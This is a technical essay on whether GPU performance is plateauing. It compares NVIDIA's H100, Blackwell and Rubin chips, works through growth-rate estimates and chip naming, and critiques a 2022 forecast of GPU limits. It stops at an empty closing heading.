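# Limits to GPU performance, and how far linking many GPUs can replace faster chips

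## What GPU performance means and what would count as a plateau

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic circuits that work simultaneously. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but AI developers now use them, along with similar chips such as Google's TPU, to train and run neural networks. Each generation has done more arithmetic than the one before, and much of the progress in AI has depended on that growth. Several forecasters argue that single chips are now close to physical limits. However, manufacturers have begun to join chips so tightly that dozens can work on one model much as a single larger chip would. Whether GPU performance is about to level off therefore depends a good deal on the definitions of "GPU" and "performance".

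### The arithmetic and the silicon

Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that most of the computing in AI is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To find each entry in the product of two matrices, a computer multiplies the numbers in a row of the first by the matching numbers in a column of the second and adds up the results. Multiplying one pair and adding the result to the total is called a multiply-add, which counts as two operations. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³ multiply-adds, or about 137 billion operations. Thousands of circuits can divide this work because no entry in the product depends on any other. Peake estimates that training a frontier model takes about 10²⁵ multiply-adds.

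The circuits consist of transistors, tiny switches that a voltage turns on or off. Chipmakers use light to print the circuits onto discs of silicon, a process called lithography, and then cut the discs into single pieces called dies. An ordinary die can be no larger than the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. A package is the unit that goes onto a circuit board, and it contains one or more dies and their memory. "GPU" below means a package unless the text specifies a die.

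Two NVIDIA products will serve as examples. The 2022 H100 has one 814 mm² die with 80 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA's white paper on the chip. Rubin, now in production, has two reticle-sized dies and 336 billion transistors in a package, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Node names such as "3 nm" no longer give the size of anything on the chip, but they still mislead people. *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin's 2023 essay on the end of Moore's law, treats 3 nm as the size of current transistors, yet elsewhere puts the features of conventional transistors in the tens of nanometres.

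### Peak FLOP/s

The headline speed of a GPU is its peak FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of fractional numbers) it could do per second if every circuit were busy on every clock cycle.

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × 2 × clock rate

The 2 is there because each unit can finish one multiply-add per tick. The H100 has 132 blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and each has 128 units for FP32, the number format that spends 32 bits on every number. At a clock rate of about 1.98 GHz this gives

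132 × 128 × 2 × 1.98 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.7 × 10¹³

or 67 teraFLOP/s (trillions per second), which is the figure on NVIDIA's product page. The earlier white paper had a preliminary 60 teraFLOP/s for the same units, equivalent to a clock of about 1.78 GHz. The full die in fact has 144 blocks. NVIDIA builds in spares so that it can switch off defective blocks and still sell the die, as Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, point out.

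Matrix multiplication mostly runs on separate circuits called tensor cores, which multiply small matrices directly. The H100 has 528 of them, and each completes 512 multiply-adds per clock tick with 16-bit numbers. At about 1.83 GHz, the same formula gives 989 teraFLOP/s, about fifteen times the FP32 figure.

Engineers can raise a GPU's peak by adding blocks, doing more arithmetic in each block, or raising the clock. Rubin does all three. Chu and colleagues report that, compared with Blackwell, the previous generation, Rubin has 224 blocks instead of 160, tensor cores twice as wide for 4-bit numbers, and a clock of 2.38 GHz instead of 1.90 GHz. These increases of 1.4, 2 and 1.25 times multiply to 3.5, which accounts for the whole rise in 4-bit peak from 10 to 35 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand teraFLOP/s). The wider tensor cores don't speed up 16-bit work, where the gain is only about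 1.6-fold.

Real workloads fall short of the peak because circuits sit idle while they wait for data. The share of peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation, which Constantin puts at 30 to 75 per cent at best in training. The total arithmetic in a training run is then

compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

One H100 running constantly at its 16-bit peak would need about 640 years to perform Peake's 10²⁵ multiply-adds. Finishing in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation would take roughly 5,900 H100s. Developers therefore already rely on the number of GPUs as well as the speed of each one, and the open question is how well adding GPUs can continue to substitute for faster ones.

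### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

The phrase "Moore's law" often covers two regularities with quite different histories.

Moore's law is an observation about the number of transistors manufacturers put on a chip, and it implies nothing about speed or heat. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip, at the size where each component costs least, was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years. Constantin notes that the count has kept growing but that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. On that evidence, the law has held as it is popularly understood but not by Moore's own criterion of cost.

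Dennard scaling, described by Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM in 1974, keeps power per unit area constant as transistors shrink. Engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor *k*. The power that a switching transistor draws is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. C falls by *k*, V² falls by *k*², and f can rise by *k*, so power per transistor falls by *k*². Area also falls by *k*², so the same area of silicon can hold *k*² as many transistors, each switching *k* times as fast, without running hotter.

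This ended around 2005, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage without too much current leaking through transistors that were switched off. Constantin dates the flattening of clock speeds to 2004, though GPU clocks, which started lower, have still risen slowly, as Rubin's did. Peake cites the effect on ordinary processors, whose speed on a single thread of instructions grew 52 per cent a year in the 1980s and 3 per cent a year by 2018. Chips have kept gaining transistors since then, but the extra transistors now produce extra heat. The H100 draws up to 700 watts and Rubin up to 2,300.

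### Three levels of link

Data reaches the arithmetic units over links that get slower with distance. The shortest links are inside the package and connect the dies to each other and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. On Rubin, the memory link carries 19.2 terabytes per second, according to NVIDIA's current specifications. NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, links the packages in a rack at 3 terabytes per second per package. Packages with links this fast form a scale-up domain, meaning they can share the work of a single layer of a model. A slower scale-out network, at 0.45 terabytes per second per package, joins these domains into a cluster.

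NVIDIA's bandwidth figures for NVLink and the network count traffic in both directions, so a Rubin package can send only 1.5 terabytes per second over NVLink and 0.225 over the network. Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that NVIDIA lowered its bandwidth figures in autumn 2026. The earlier figures were 22 terabytes per second for memory and 3.6 for NVLink.

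How much slow links reduce performance depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a workload performs per byte moved. Rubin's 16-bit peak is 4 petaFLOP/s. To sustain it, a workload must do about 210 operations for every byte that comes from HBM, 1,300 for every byte that crosses NVLink, and 8,900 for every byte on the scale-out network. A workload that does fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time. Much of the traffic between packages consists of collective operations, in which every chip in a group exchanges data, so one slow chip can delay the rest.

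### Five things that could plateau

Someone who predicts that GPU performance will level off could mean FLOP/s per die, per package, per watt, per dollar (price-performance) or per linked system. These measures can diverge, as they did between the H100 and Rubin. The peak figures in the table come from NVIDIA, and the power figure for Rubin comes from Chu and colleagues.

| Peak performance | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Ratio |
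|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, per die | 67 teraFLOP/s | 65 teraFLOP/s | 0.97 |
| 16-bit, per die | 0.99 petaFLOP/s | 2.0 petaFLOP/s | 2.0 |
| 16-bit, per package | 0.99 petaFLOP/s | 4.0 petaFLOP/s | 4.0 |
| 16-bit, per watt | 1.4 teraFLOP/s | 1.7 teraFLOP/s | 1.2 |
| 16-bit, per scale-up domain | 7.9 petaFLOP/s (8 packages) | 288 petaFLOP/s (72 packages) | 36 |

FP32 performance per die stopped improving in 2022. This is partly because NVIDIA chose to focus on tensor cores for short number formats, which it expects most AI work to use, so the flat FP32 figure is weak evidence of a physical limit.

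The per-watt row is more worrying. It compares the packages at maximum power, which puts Rubin at a disadvantage because Chu and colleagues report a second setting, 1,800 watts, that NVIDIA considers more efficient. But NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre full of Rubin packages works out to 1.6 teraFLOP/s per watt, so the gain in 16-bit efficiency still looks small.

The 36-fold gain per linked system comes from packages that are four times as fast and a group that is nine times as large. It also depends on the baseline, which here is the standard H100 server with eight packages. The white paper also describes a switch system that could link 256 H100 packages over NVLink. In theory, that system would reach 253 petaFLOP/s, not far below a Rubin rack.

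Price-performance is harder to judge from a specification sheet because it depends on what buyers pay. For example, in SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark, which NVIDIA cites, generating a million tokens (word fragments) with an open model in April 2026 cost about 9 cents on an H100 and about 2 cents on a Blackwell B200. The two chips ran different software, so some of that 4.5-fold difference comes from the software rather than the chips.

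Even the 16-bit figures on NVIDIA's product pages are not directly comparable. The H100 page lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s, which assumes structured sparsity, a shortcut in which half of the values in a matrix are zero and the chip skips them. Patel and colleagues say that no one uses this shortcut and call the dense figure of 989, which does not assume it, the real-world measure. NVIDIA's Rubin page gives a dense figure for the same format. Dense 16-bit performance per package quadrupled from the H100 to Rubin, but it appears only to have doubled if the listed figures are compared.

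### What counts as one GPU

NVIDIA has changed its mind about what counts as one GPU. Its Blackwell rack, named NVL72, holds 72 packages with two dies each. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said of the two-die Blackwell package, "We call that one chip a GPU. And that was wrong," according to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. From then on each die was to count as a GPU, and the coming Rubin rack, again with 72 packages, became NVL144. In late December 2025, Chu and colleagues report, NVIDIA changed the name back to NVL72. Neither name change altered the amount of hardware in the rack.

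NVIDIA has since reused the old labels with new meanings. In 2025, NVL576 meant one planned rack of 144 packages with four dies each. By March 2026, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) in *Nvidia*, NVL576 meant eight racks of 72 packages each, and NVL144 meant a single rack of 144 packages, code-named Kyber. The Kyber rack has reportedly been delayed to 2028 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*), though NVIDIA responded that its roadmap was intact.

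Huang reasonably argued that the die is the steadier unit to count, because NVIDIA may change how it assembles dies into packages from time to time. But under a die count, a manufacturer can claim more GPUs by cutting its silicon into smaller pieces. Patel and colleagues joked that AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, could have used NVIDIA's rule to advertise an ordinary server with eight MI300X packages as 64 GPUs, since each package contains eight compute dies.

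Forecasters can see Moore's law holding or slowing sharply, depending on whether they count transistors per package or per die. From the H100 to Rubin, transistors per package rose 4.2-fold in four years, almost exactly Moore's doubling every two years. Transistors per die rose at most 2.1-fold, or about one doubling, over the same period.

### Two claims to test

The argument for a plateau assumes that single chips are near their limit. In a 2023 essay, Constantin gives one estimate that transistors will shrink until about 2030, when thermal noise would start to flip them, and another that lithography will reach its resolution limit around 2029. Manufacturers could still stack transistors in layers or design more specialised circuits, and Constantin allows for a tenfold gain in density from such methods by 2030, so the claim is stronger for a single flat die than for hardware built from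 multiple dies.

The reply is that linking GPUs can make up for whatever a single chip fails to deliver. Chu and colleagues describe the Rubin rack as "a single distributed accelerator". Huang went further in NVIDIA's March 2026 keynote, saying that Moore's law would have brought "a couple of steps" in two years, whereas designing the whole system together would raise the output of a one-gigawatt data centre 350-fold (*Transcript*, 2026). This is a vendor's projection, and it measures output in tokens rather than FLOP/s. Part of the gain comes from software and from a second type of chip that works alongside the GPUs, so the figure does not measure the effect of linking alone.

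Constantin doubted that more chips could substitute for faster ones at all. Chips that share a job spend more time exchanging data as the group grows, and memory bandwidth had risen only 30-fold in twenty years while FLOP/s rose 90,000-fold. If that continued, Constantin argued, useful compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030. The memory objection is much weaker now, since bandwidth per package rose from 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100 to 19.2 on Rubin, and each package added to a rack adds its own memory. But chips still spend more time exchanging data as the group grows.

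## How fast single GPUs have improved

If single chips are close to their limits, they should already be improving more slowly. From 2007 to 2025, the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled about every year and a half, but since 2022 the 16-bit speed of each die has doubled only once. NVIDIA's other gains have come from putting two dies in a package and speeding up arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits. Published growth rates for GPUs range from 23 to 138 per cent a year, mainly because analysts disagree about which of these gains to count.

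### The MIT study

A detailed record comes from Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. The four MIT researchers collected datasheet figures for 102 GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. To each measure they fitted a curve of constant growth,

Y = αe^(βt)

where t is the release year and β sets the rate. The doubling time is then ln 2 / β. For 16-bit speed β is about 0.48, which means growth of 62 per cent a year and a doubling every 1.43 years. The researchers also fitted the curve to a smaller set containing only the fastest GPU of each year.

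| Measure | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time, all GPUs | Doubling time, fastest GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 1.43 years | 1.3 years |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 1.67 years | 1.5 years |
| FP64 speed, GPUs with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 years | 2.0 years |
| FP64 speed, GPUs with few 64-bit units | 20% | 3.79 years | – |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years | 2.7 years |
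| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 2.7 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years | 3.4 years |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years | 8.5 years |

The fastest GPUs improved slightly faster than the rest, but their prices and power ratings rose much faster. Memory bandwidth grew much more slowly than arithmetic speed, so more workloads now wait for data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that memory improved even more slowly, doubling about every four years.

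Some of the growth in the table comes from how the researchers built their series. NVIDIA's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the researchers used the 32-bit speed of the older ones. They switched to tensor-core figures when those became available, in 2017 for 16-bit work and 2020 for 32-bit. They also counted a package with two dies as one GPU.

The switch matters most for FP32. Tensor cores handle 32-bit numbers in a format called TF32, which keeps only 19 of the bits. Epoch AI's hardware list puts the H100 at 490 teraFLOP/s in TF32, about seven times its true FP32 speed. The doubling time of 1.67 years therefore doesn't describe full 32-bit arithmetic, which has not improved per die since 2022.

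These are all peak figures. They assume a clock rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues say a GPU can hold only briefly before it overheats.

The researchers doubt that the trends will continue at these rates. They argue that many of the gains came from short-term measures, such as shorter number formats and extra dies, which may soon bring diminishing returns.

### Why other estimates are slower

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) put the doubling time at 2.3 years for 47 AI chips. Epoch AI's later figure for 16-bit speed is the same, equivalent to growth of 36 per cent a year. Over 18 years, that rate compounds to about 250-fold, while MIT's figure of 62 per cent a year compounds to about 6,000-fold.

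Tensor cores account for most of the gap between Epoch's and MIT's growth rates. Epoch fits separate trends to ordinary circuits and tensor cores, and treats the move from FP32 to 16-bit tensor cores as a one-off gain of about tenfold. The MIT researchers put both kinds of circuit in one series, so the jump raises their growth rate. Adding a tenfold jump to Epoch's trend over 18 years would lift it from 36 to about 55 per cent a year, roughly 70 per cent of the way to MIT's figure. This estimate is rough because Epoch based the tenfold figure on limited data and the two samples cover slightly different years.

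The choice of devices probably explains much of the rest. Epoch's list includes gaming cards such as the GeForce RTX 4090, AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and various Chinese chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives a lot of weight to hardware that AI developers seldom use. The objection is fair, but their own sample has a milder version of the problem because it doesn't weight GPUs by sales either. It contains 14 models from NVIDIA's 2012 Kepler generation and only seven from the H100's generation.

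An estimate by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, which the MIT study also discusses, fits this explanation. They pooled every class of GPU, left out tensor cores, and found growth of only 23 per cent a year.

The MIT series is the better guide to what AI developers could buy in the past, because tensor cores do most of the arithmetic in AI. I would put more weight on Epoch's rate for forecasting, since NVIDIA can introduce tensor cores only once. But Epoch hasn't cleanly separated tensor cores from ordinary circuits. It lists the H100 at 0.13 petaFLOP/s on ordinary 16-bit circuits and 0.99 on tensor cores, but lists the B200 at 2.2 petaFLOP/s for both. Epoch's 36 per cent rate therefore probably includes some of the jump from tensor cores.

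### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, is a much faster rate of improvement. In its 2020 wording, GPU performance increases 25-fold every five years, or doubles every 1.1 years. In 2022, Epoch AI compared this rate with data on 470 GPUs and found the law "strongly overstated".

NVIDIA presented a steeper version at the Computex trade show in 2024, in which performance rose a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 teraFLOP/s on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 on Blackwell. That is growth of 138 per cent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the Blackwell figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. They consider it implausible that number formats can keep getting shorter, so they reject the law as a forecast.

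The datasheets make it possible to split the thousandfold gain into its parts:

1,050 ≈ 4 × 2 × 6.3 × 2 × 10.4

The first 4 comes from the shorter format and the first 2 from sparsity. The 6.3 reflects the step from the P100 to the 2017 V100, which introduced tensor cores. The next 2 comes from Blackwell's second die. Without these factors, Huang's law amounts to a gain of about ten times in 16-bit tensor-core speed per die between 2017 and 2024. That is a doubling every 2.1 years, similar to the pace of Moore's law.

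The other gains were still useful to developers whose models could use them. A model that works as well in 4 bits as in 16 runs faster in 4. But engineers can halve 4 bits only twice more before they reach a single bit.

### From the H100 to Rubin

The same approach works in more detail for the latest generations. A package's peak speed is the product of four quantities:

peak FLOP/s = dies × transistors per die × clock rate × operations per transistor per tick

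The last factor depends on circuit design, especially on how much silicon the engineers devote to arithmetic in a given format. In the table, it is the gain that the other factors don't explain. Comparisons across formats need a fifth factor, equal to 2 for each halving of the number of bits, because tensor cores have usually doubled in speed each time.

The table's peak figures come from NVIDIA and Epoch AI and assume no sparsity. The clock rates come from Chu and colleagues. The lowest-precision format is 8-bit on the H100 and 4-bit on Blackwell and Rubin.

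| Source of gain | H100 to Blackwell, 16-bit | Blackwell to Rubin, 16-bit | H100 to Blackwell, lowest format | Blackwell to Rubin, lowest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dies | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Transistors per die | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| Clock rate | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| Circuit design | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.73 |
| Number format | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
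| **Total** | **2.5** | **1.6** | **5.1** | **3.5** |
| **Per die, at a fixed format** | **1.3** | **1.6** | **1.3** | **3.5** |

Transistors per die is a proxy for transistor density. It slightly overstates the density gain if the newer dies are larger, but the H100's die was already close to the reticle limit, so newer dies could not be much larger.

"Blackwell" here means the version in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks. The B200 in ordinary eight-GPU servers is a little slower, at 2.2 petaFLOP/s instead of 2.5. *Nvidia's B200*, a test of the chip by the hardware site Chips and Cheese, reports that 148 of a possible 160 blocks are active. With the B200 as the Blackwell chip, 16-bit speed rises 2.2-fold from H100 to Blackwell and 1.8-fold from Blackwell to Rubin, which is still about fourfold in total.

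In the first step, most of the 16-bit gain came from the second die. NVIDIA made Blackwell on a variant of the H100's manufacturing process, so it couldn't rely on much smaller transistors. The Next Platform, a trade publication, split the gain in the same way. It found that performance per die rose by about 25 per cent, the second die doubled the total, and the move to 4-bit numbers doubled it again.

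Rubin has the same number of dies as Blackwell, but NVIDIA moved to a 3 nm process, which allowed many more transistors and a faster clock. Those two changes alone would have doubled 16-bit speed, but the actual gain was 1.6-fold, apparently because NVIDIA used much of the new silicon for the wider tensor cores, which speed up only the shorter formats. The extra blocks and faster clock should still have produced a 1.75-fold gain at 16 bits, so Rubin may run 16-bit work at a lower clock.

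At 16 bits, growth in speed per die has clearly slowed. Speed rose eightfold in just over five years between the V100 and the H100, which each had one die, doubling every 1.7 years. From the H100 to Rubin, speed per die took four years to double. At 8 bits, though, it rose 4.4-fold over the same four years, from about 2 to 8.75 petaFLOP/s, doubling every 1.9 years.

Tracking progress by 16-bit (FP16) speed alone can mislead. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out shorter formats because they expected them to improve in step with FP16. But on Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, rather than the usual two times, so a forecaster who looked only at FP16 would miss most of what NVIDIA did with the new process.

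Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 revision of Blackwell, shows how much designers can gain by reallocating silicon. NVIDIA raised 4-bit speed from 10 to 15 petaFLOP/s with the same manufacturing process, number of dies and transistor count, while 8-bit speed stayed at 5. It also cut back the 64-bit units that scientific simulations need, and the MIT researchers presume it reused those transistors for shorter number formats. AMD chose differently, and its top GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 64-bit arithmetic. Such gains are limited because a company can't reallocate the same silicon twice.

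Gains in speed per watt have slowed. In the MIT data, 16-bit speed per watt grew 55 per cent a year among the fastest GPUs. From the H100 to Rubin, at maximum rated power, it grew only about 5 per cent a year. 8-bit speed per watt grew faster, at about 28 per cent a year, but this was still roughly half the earlier 16-bit rate.

NVIDIA's headline figure for Rubin, 50 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit work, is higher than any in the table. That figure depends on sparsity. Blackwell's comparable figure is 20 petaFLOP/s, so the gain is 2.5-fold, although Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes Rubin's figure as five times Blackwell's speed. Rubin's sparsity may prove more useful than earlier versions because NVIDIA claims that most models can use it without modification, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

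### Performance per dollar

If a faster GPU also costs more, it adds less to the computing power a developer can afford. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that FP32 speed per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years from 2006 to 2021, or about 33 per cent growth a year. Among the 26 GPUs in its sample that researchers had used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years. The MIT study's figure for 16-bit speed per dollar is similar, at 41 per cent a year, or a doubling every two years. The MIT researchers dropped about a third of their GPUs from this calculation because they couldn't find prices. Large customers usually negotiate their own prices.

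Epoch AI currently estimates a faster rate of improvement. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year (90 per cent confidence interval: 36 to 66 per cent), so performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

For this estimate, Epoch added up the peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter and divided it by what buyers spent, in constant 2025 dollars. Popular chips therefore count for more. Epoch also multiplied each chip's peak by the number of bits in its format, so switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doesn't raise a chip's adjusted performance unless its 4-bit circuits are unusually fast. Epoch puts the gain from the P100 to Blackwell Ultra at about 200-fold, which matches the result of using Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit peak. Using its 16-bit peak would give about 130-fold.

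The two Epoch estimates don't show that progress has sped up, because they use different methods. The earlier one counts every GPU model equally and ignores tensor cores, while the later one weights chips by spending and includes Google's and Amazon's chips. Epoch prices those chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, without the large margin that NVIDIA charges, which makes them look like better value.

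Growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. From the first quarter of the series to the last, it rose 2.5-fold, or about 40 per cent a year, somewhat less than the fitted trend of 49 per cent. I wouldn't extrapolate that trend very far, because the series covers only 12 quarters and one big change of generation.

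Higher prices also offset part of Blackwell's gain. The rack version has 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed but only 1.76 times its performance per dollar, which implies that it costs about 1.4 times as much.

Epoch's series ends in 2025, before Rubin, but early tests suggest another jump. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (July 2026) reported in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that a Rubin rack running the open model DeepSeek R1 delivered five times the performance per dollar of a Blackwell rack. Peak 4-bit speed rose only 3.5-fold, so faster arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, even if Rubin racks cost no more than Blackwell racks. The tests used engineering samples and compared whole racks, so the results also include any gains from faster memory, links and software.

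## A 2022 forecast that GPUs stop improving between 2027 and 2035

Past growth rates alone can't show when GPUs will stop improving or how fast they will be by then. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast that GPUs made with ordinary transistors would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The forecast covers FP32 speed on a GPU's ordinary circuits, not its tensor cores.

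NVIDIA's Rubin has already passed the lower end of that range, at 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The forecast could still prove right, since the upper end is almost eight times Rubin's speed. But NVIDIA has moved away from the kind of design the forecast assumed, and FP32 speed is now a poor guide to how fast a GPU runs AI models.

### Predicting speed from two features

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They started with 21 features and kept six that changed steadily over time and could plausibly affect speed. A "core" in their data is one FP32 arithmetic unit, so the H100 has 16,896 cores. "Process size" is the number in the name of the process node, such as 7 for "7 nm".

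They then measured how much of the variation in FP32 speed the features explained, with both speed and features on a logarithmic scale. The measure was r-squared, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

| Features | r-squared |
|---|---|
| Process size | 0.508 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.802 |
| Number of cores | 0.936 |
| Number of cores and process size | 0.950 |
| All six | 0.968 |

The researchers chose the model with cores and process size, because the other four features added little and all six were correlated with each other. Their fitted formula is

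log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

Doubling the number of cores therefore raises the predicted speed by 89 per cent. Halving the process size raises it by 32 per cent if the number of cores stays the same.

The close fit is less impressive because peak speed depends only on the number of cores and the clock rate, so it can mostly be predicted from the number of cores alone. Process size is probably a proxy for the clock rate, which rose as transistors shrank.

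Predicting the features themselves is harder. The date predicts process size well, with an r-squared of 0.879, but the r-squared for the number of cores is only 0.411 because manufacturers sell large and small GPUs at the same time.

### The floor and the cap

In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.70 years and process size halved every 4.76 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cared most about the fastest GPUs, so they fitted separate trends to GPUs with unusually small process sizes and unusually many cores. They extended these trends until each reached a limit.

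The model sets a minimum process size and uses it once the trend falls below it. The researchers were unsure of this minimum, so they drew it at random from a distribution that falls mostly between 0.7 and 3 nm, with a median of 1.5 nm. They took 0.7 nm as a hard boundary because it is close to the size of a silicon atom, and because a laboratory had made a transistor with a part about that thin.

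After transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors, but a core needs some minimum number to work well, which caps the number of cores. The smallest number in the data was 600,000 per core, and GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning had at least about 2.5 million per core. The model draws the minimum a core needs from a distribution with a median of about 1.35 million.

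The published formula writes both limits as max(trend, limit), which is correct for the floor but not for the cap. The cap needs min(trend, limit), because with max the number of cores would start at the cap and later rise above it. The simulated curves do flatten, so the mistake appears to be only in the notation.

The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times with different draws. The published coefficients are enough to work through a simplified run by hand. Suppose a top GPU at the start of 2022 has 10,000 cores with 2.7 million transistors each and is made on a 5 nm process, and that both limits take their median values. The GPU would then reach the two limits in 2030 and 2033, which are also the forecast's median dates.

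| Date | Process size | Cores | Transistors per core | FP32 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2022 | 5 nm | 10,000 | 2.7 million | 2.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Early 2030 | 1.5 nm | 83,000 | 2.7 million | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| Start of 2033 | 1.5 nm | 166,000 | 1.35 million | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |

Speed grows by 34 per cent a year until the first kink in the curve, in 2030, when process size reaches its minimum. Growth then slows only to 27 per cent a year, because designers keep adding cores at the old rate. At the second kink, in 2033, each core reaches the minimum number of transistors and growth stops.

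The mild first kink is hard to believe. Designers could add cores so quickly in the past largely because transistors were shrinking. In the model, they keep adding cores just as quickly after the shrinking ends, and halve the number of transistors in each core in under three years.

The height of the plateau also depends on which GPUs the researchers used to fit the trends. When they ran the model for the median GPU instead of the fastest ones, it predicted that performance would level off between 2032 and 2044 at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Physical limits should give the same ceiling in both cases, and the median GPU should not end up faster than the best. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu noticed this and trusted the forecast for top GPUs more, but the fivefold difference between the two forecasts at the upper end suggests that the range is too narrow.

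### How newer chips compare

NVIDIA has released three generations of data-centre GPU since the forecast's data ended. The table compares NVIDIA's listed FP32 speeds for them with the speeds the 2022 formula predicts from their core counts and process sizes.

| GPU | Dies | Cores | Process size | Formula's estimate | Listed FP32 speed | Transistors per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 16,896 | 4 nm | 52 teraFLOP/s | 67 teraFLOP/s | 4.7 million |
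| B200, rack version | 2 | 18,944 | 4 nm | 57 teraFLOP/s | 80 teraFLOP/s | 11.0 million |
| Rubin (2026) | 2 | 28,672 | 3 nm | 94 teraFLOP/s | 130 teraFLOP/s | 11.7 million |

NVIDIA (2024) calls the H100's manufacturing process 4N. The B200's core count comes from Lockwood's online notes on supercomputer hardware, and its speed comes from NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200 rack. The Rubin core count assumes that each of the chip's 224 blocks has 128 cores, as in the earlier chips.

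The formula has held up well, though its estimates for all three chips are 20 to 30 per cent too low, probably because these chips have faster clocks than most GPUs in the data.

The forecast for growth in top GPUs' speed has been less accurate. It predicted that speed would double every 2.69 years before the plateau, which implies a 2.8-fold gain between 2022 and 2026. FP32 speed rose only 1.9-fold from the H100 to Rubin, doubling about every 4.2 years. Blackwell Ultra brought no gain over Blackwell, since NVIDIA lists 6 petaFLOP/s for a rack of 72 GPUs, the same as Blackwell's figure after rounding.

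GPUs have passed the lower end of the forecast's plateau range. NVIDIA's figure for Rubin, 130 teraFLOP/s, is 30 per cent above it. Other GPUs passed it earlier. AMD lists 163 teraFLOP/s for the MI300X of 2023, which has eight compute dies, and NVIDIA lists 105 for the GeForce RTX 5090, a 2025 gaming card with a single die. These speeds rule out the lowest plateaus in the range but don't refute the forecast, which allowed for speeds to keep rising until at least 2027.

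The upper end will be harder to test. If FP32 speed keeps doubling every 4.2 years, NVIDIA's best data-centre GPU will reach about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2035, which is within the forecast range even though speeds have not plateaued. The forecast would be confirmed only if speeds also stopped rising while within the range.

The last column of the table shows most clearly how GPUs have departed from the model. The model predicts that transistors per core will fall towards 1.35 million, but the number rose from 4.7 million in the H100 to 11.7 million in Rubin. NVIDIA spent the extra transistors on other circuits, including larger tensor cores. If it had built Rubin from cores of 1.35 million transistors each, the chip would have about 250,000 cores and, by the 2022 formula, a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Such a chip might well overheat, and few AI developers would want it. But the calculation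 suggests that the slow growth in FP32 speed is due mainly to NVIDIA's design choices, and much less to a shortage of transistors.

### Which assumptions matter most

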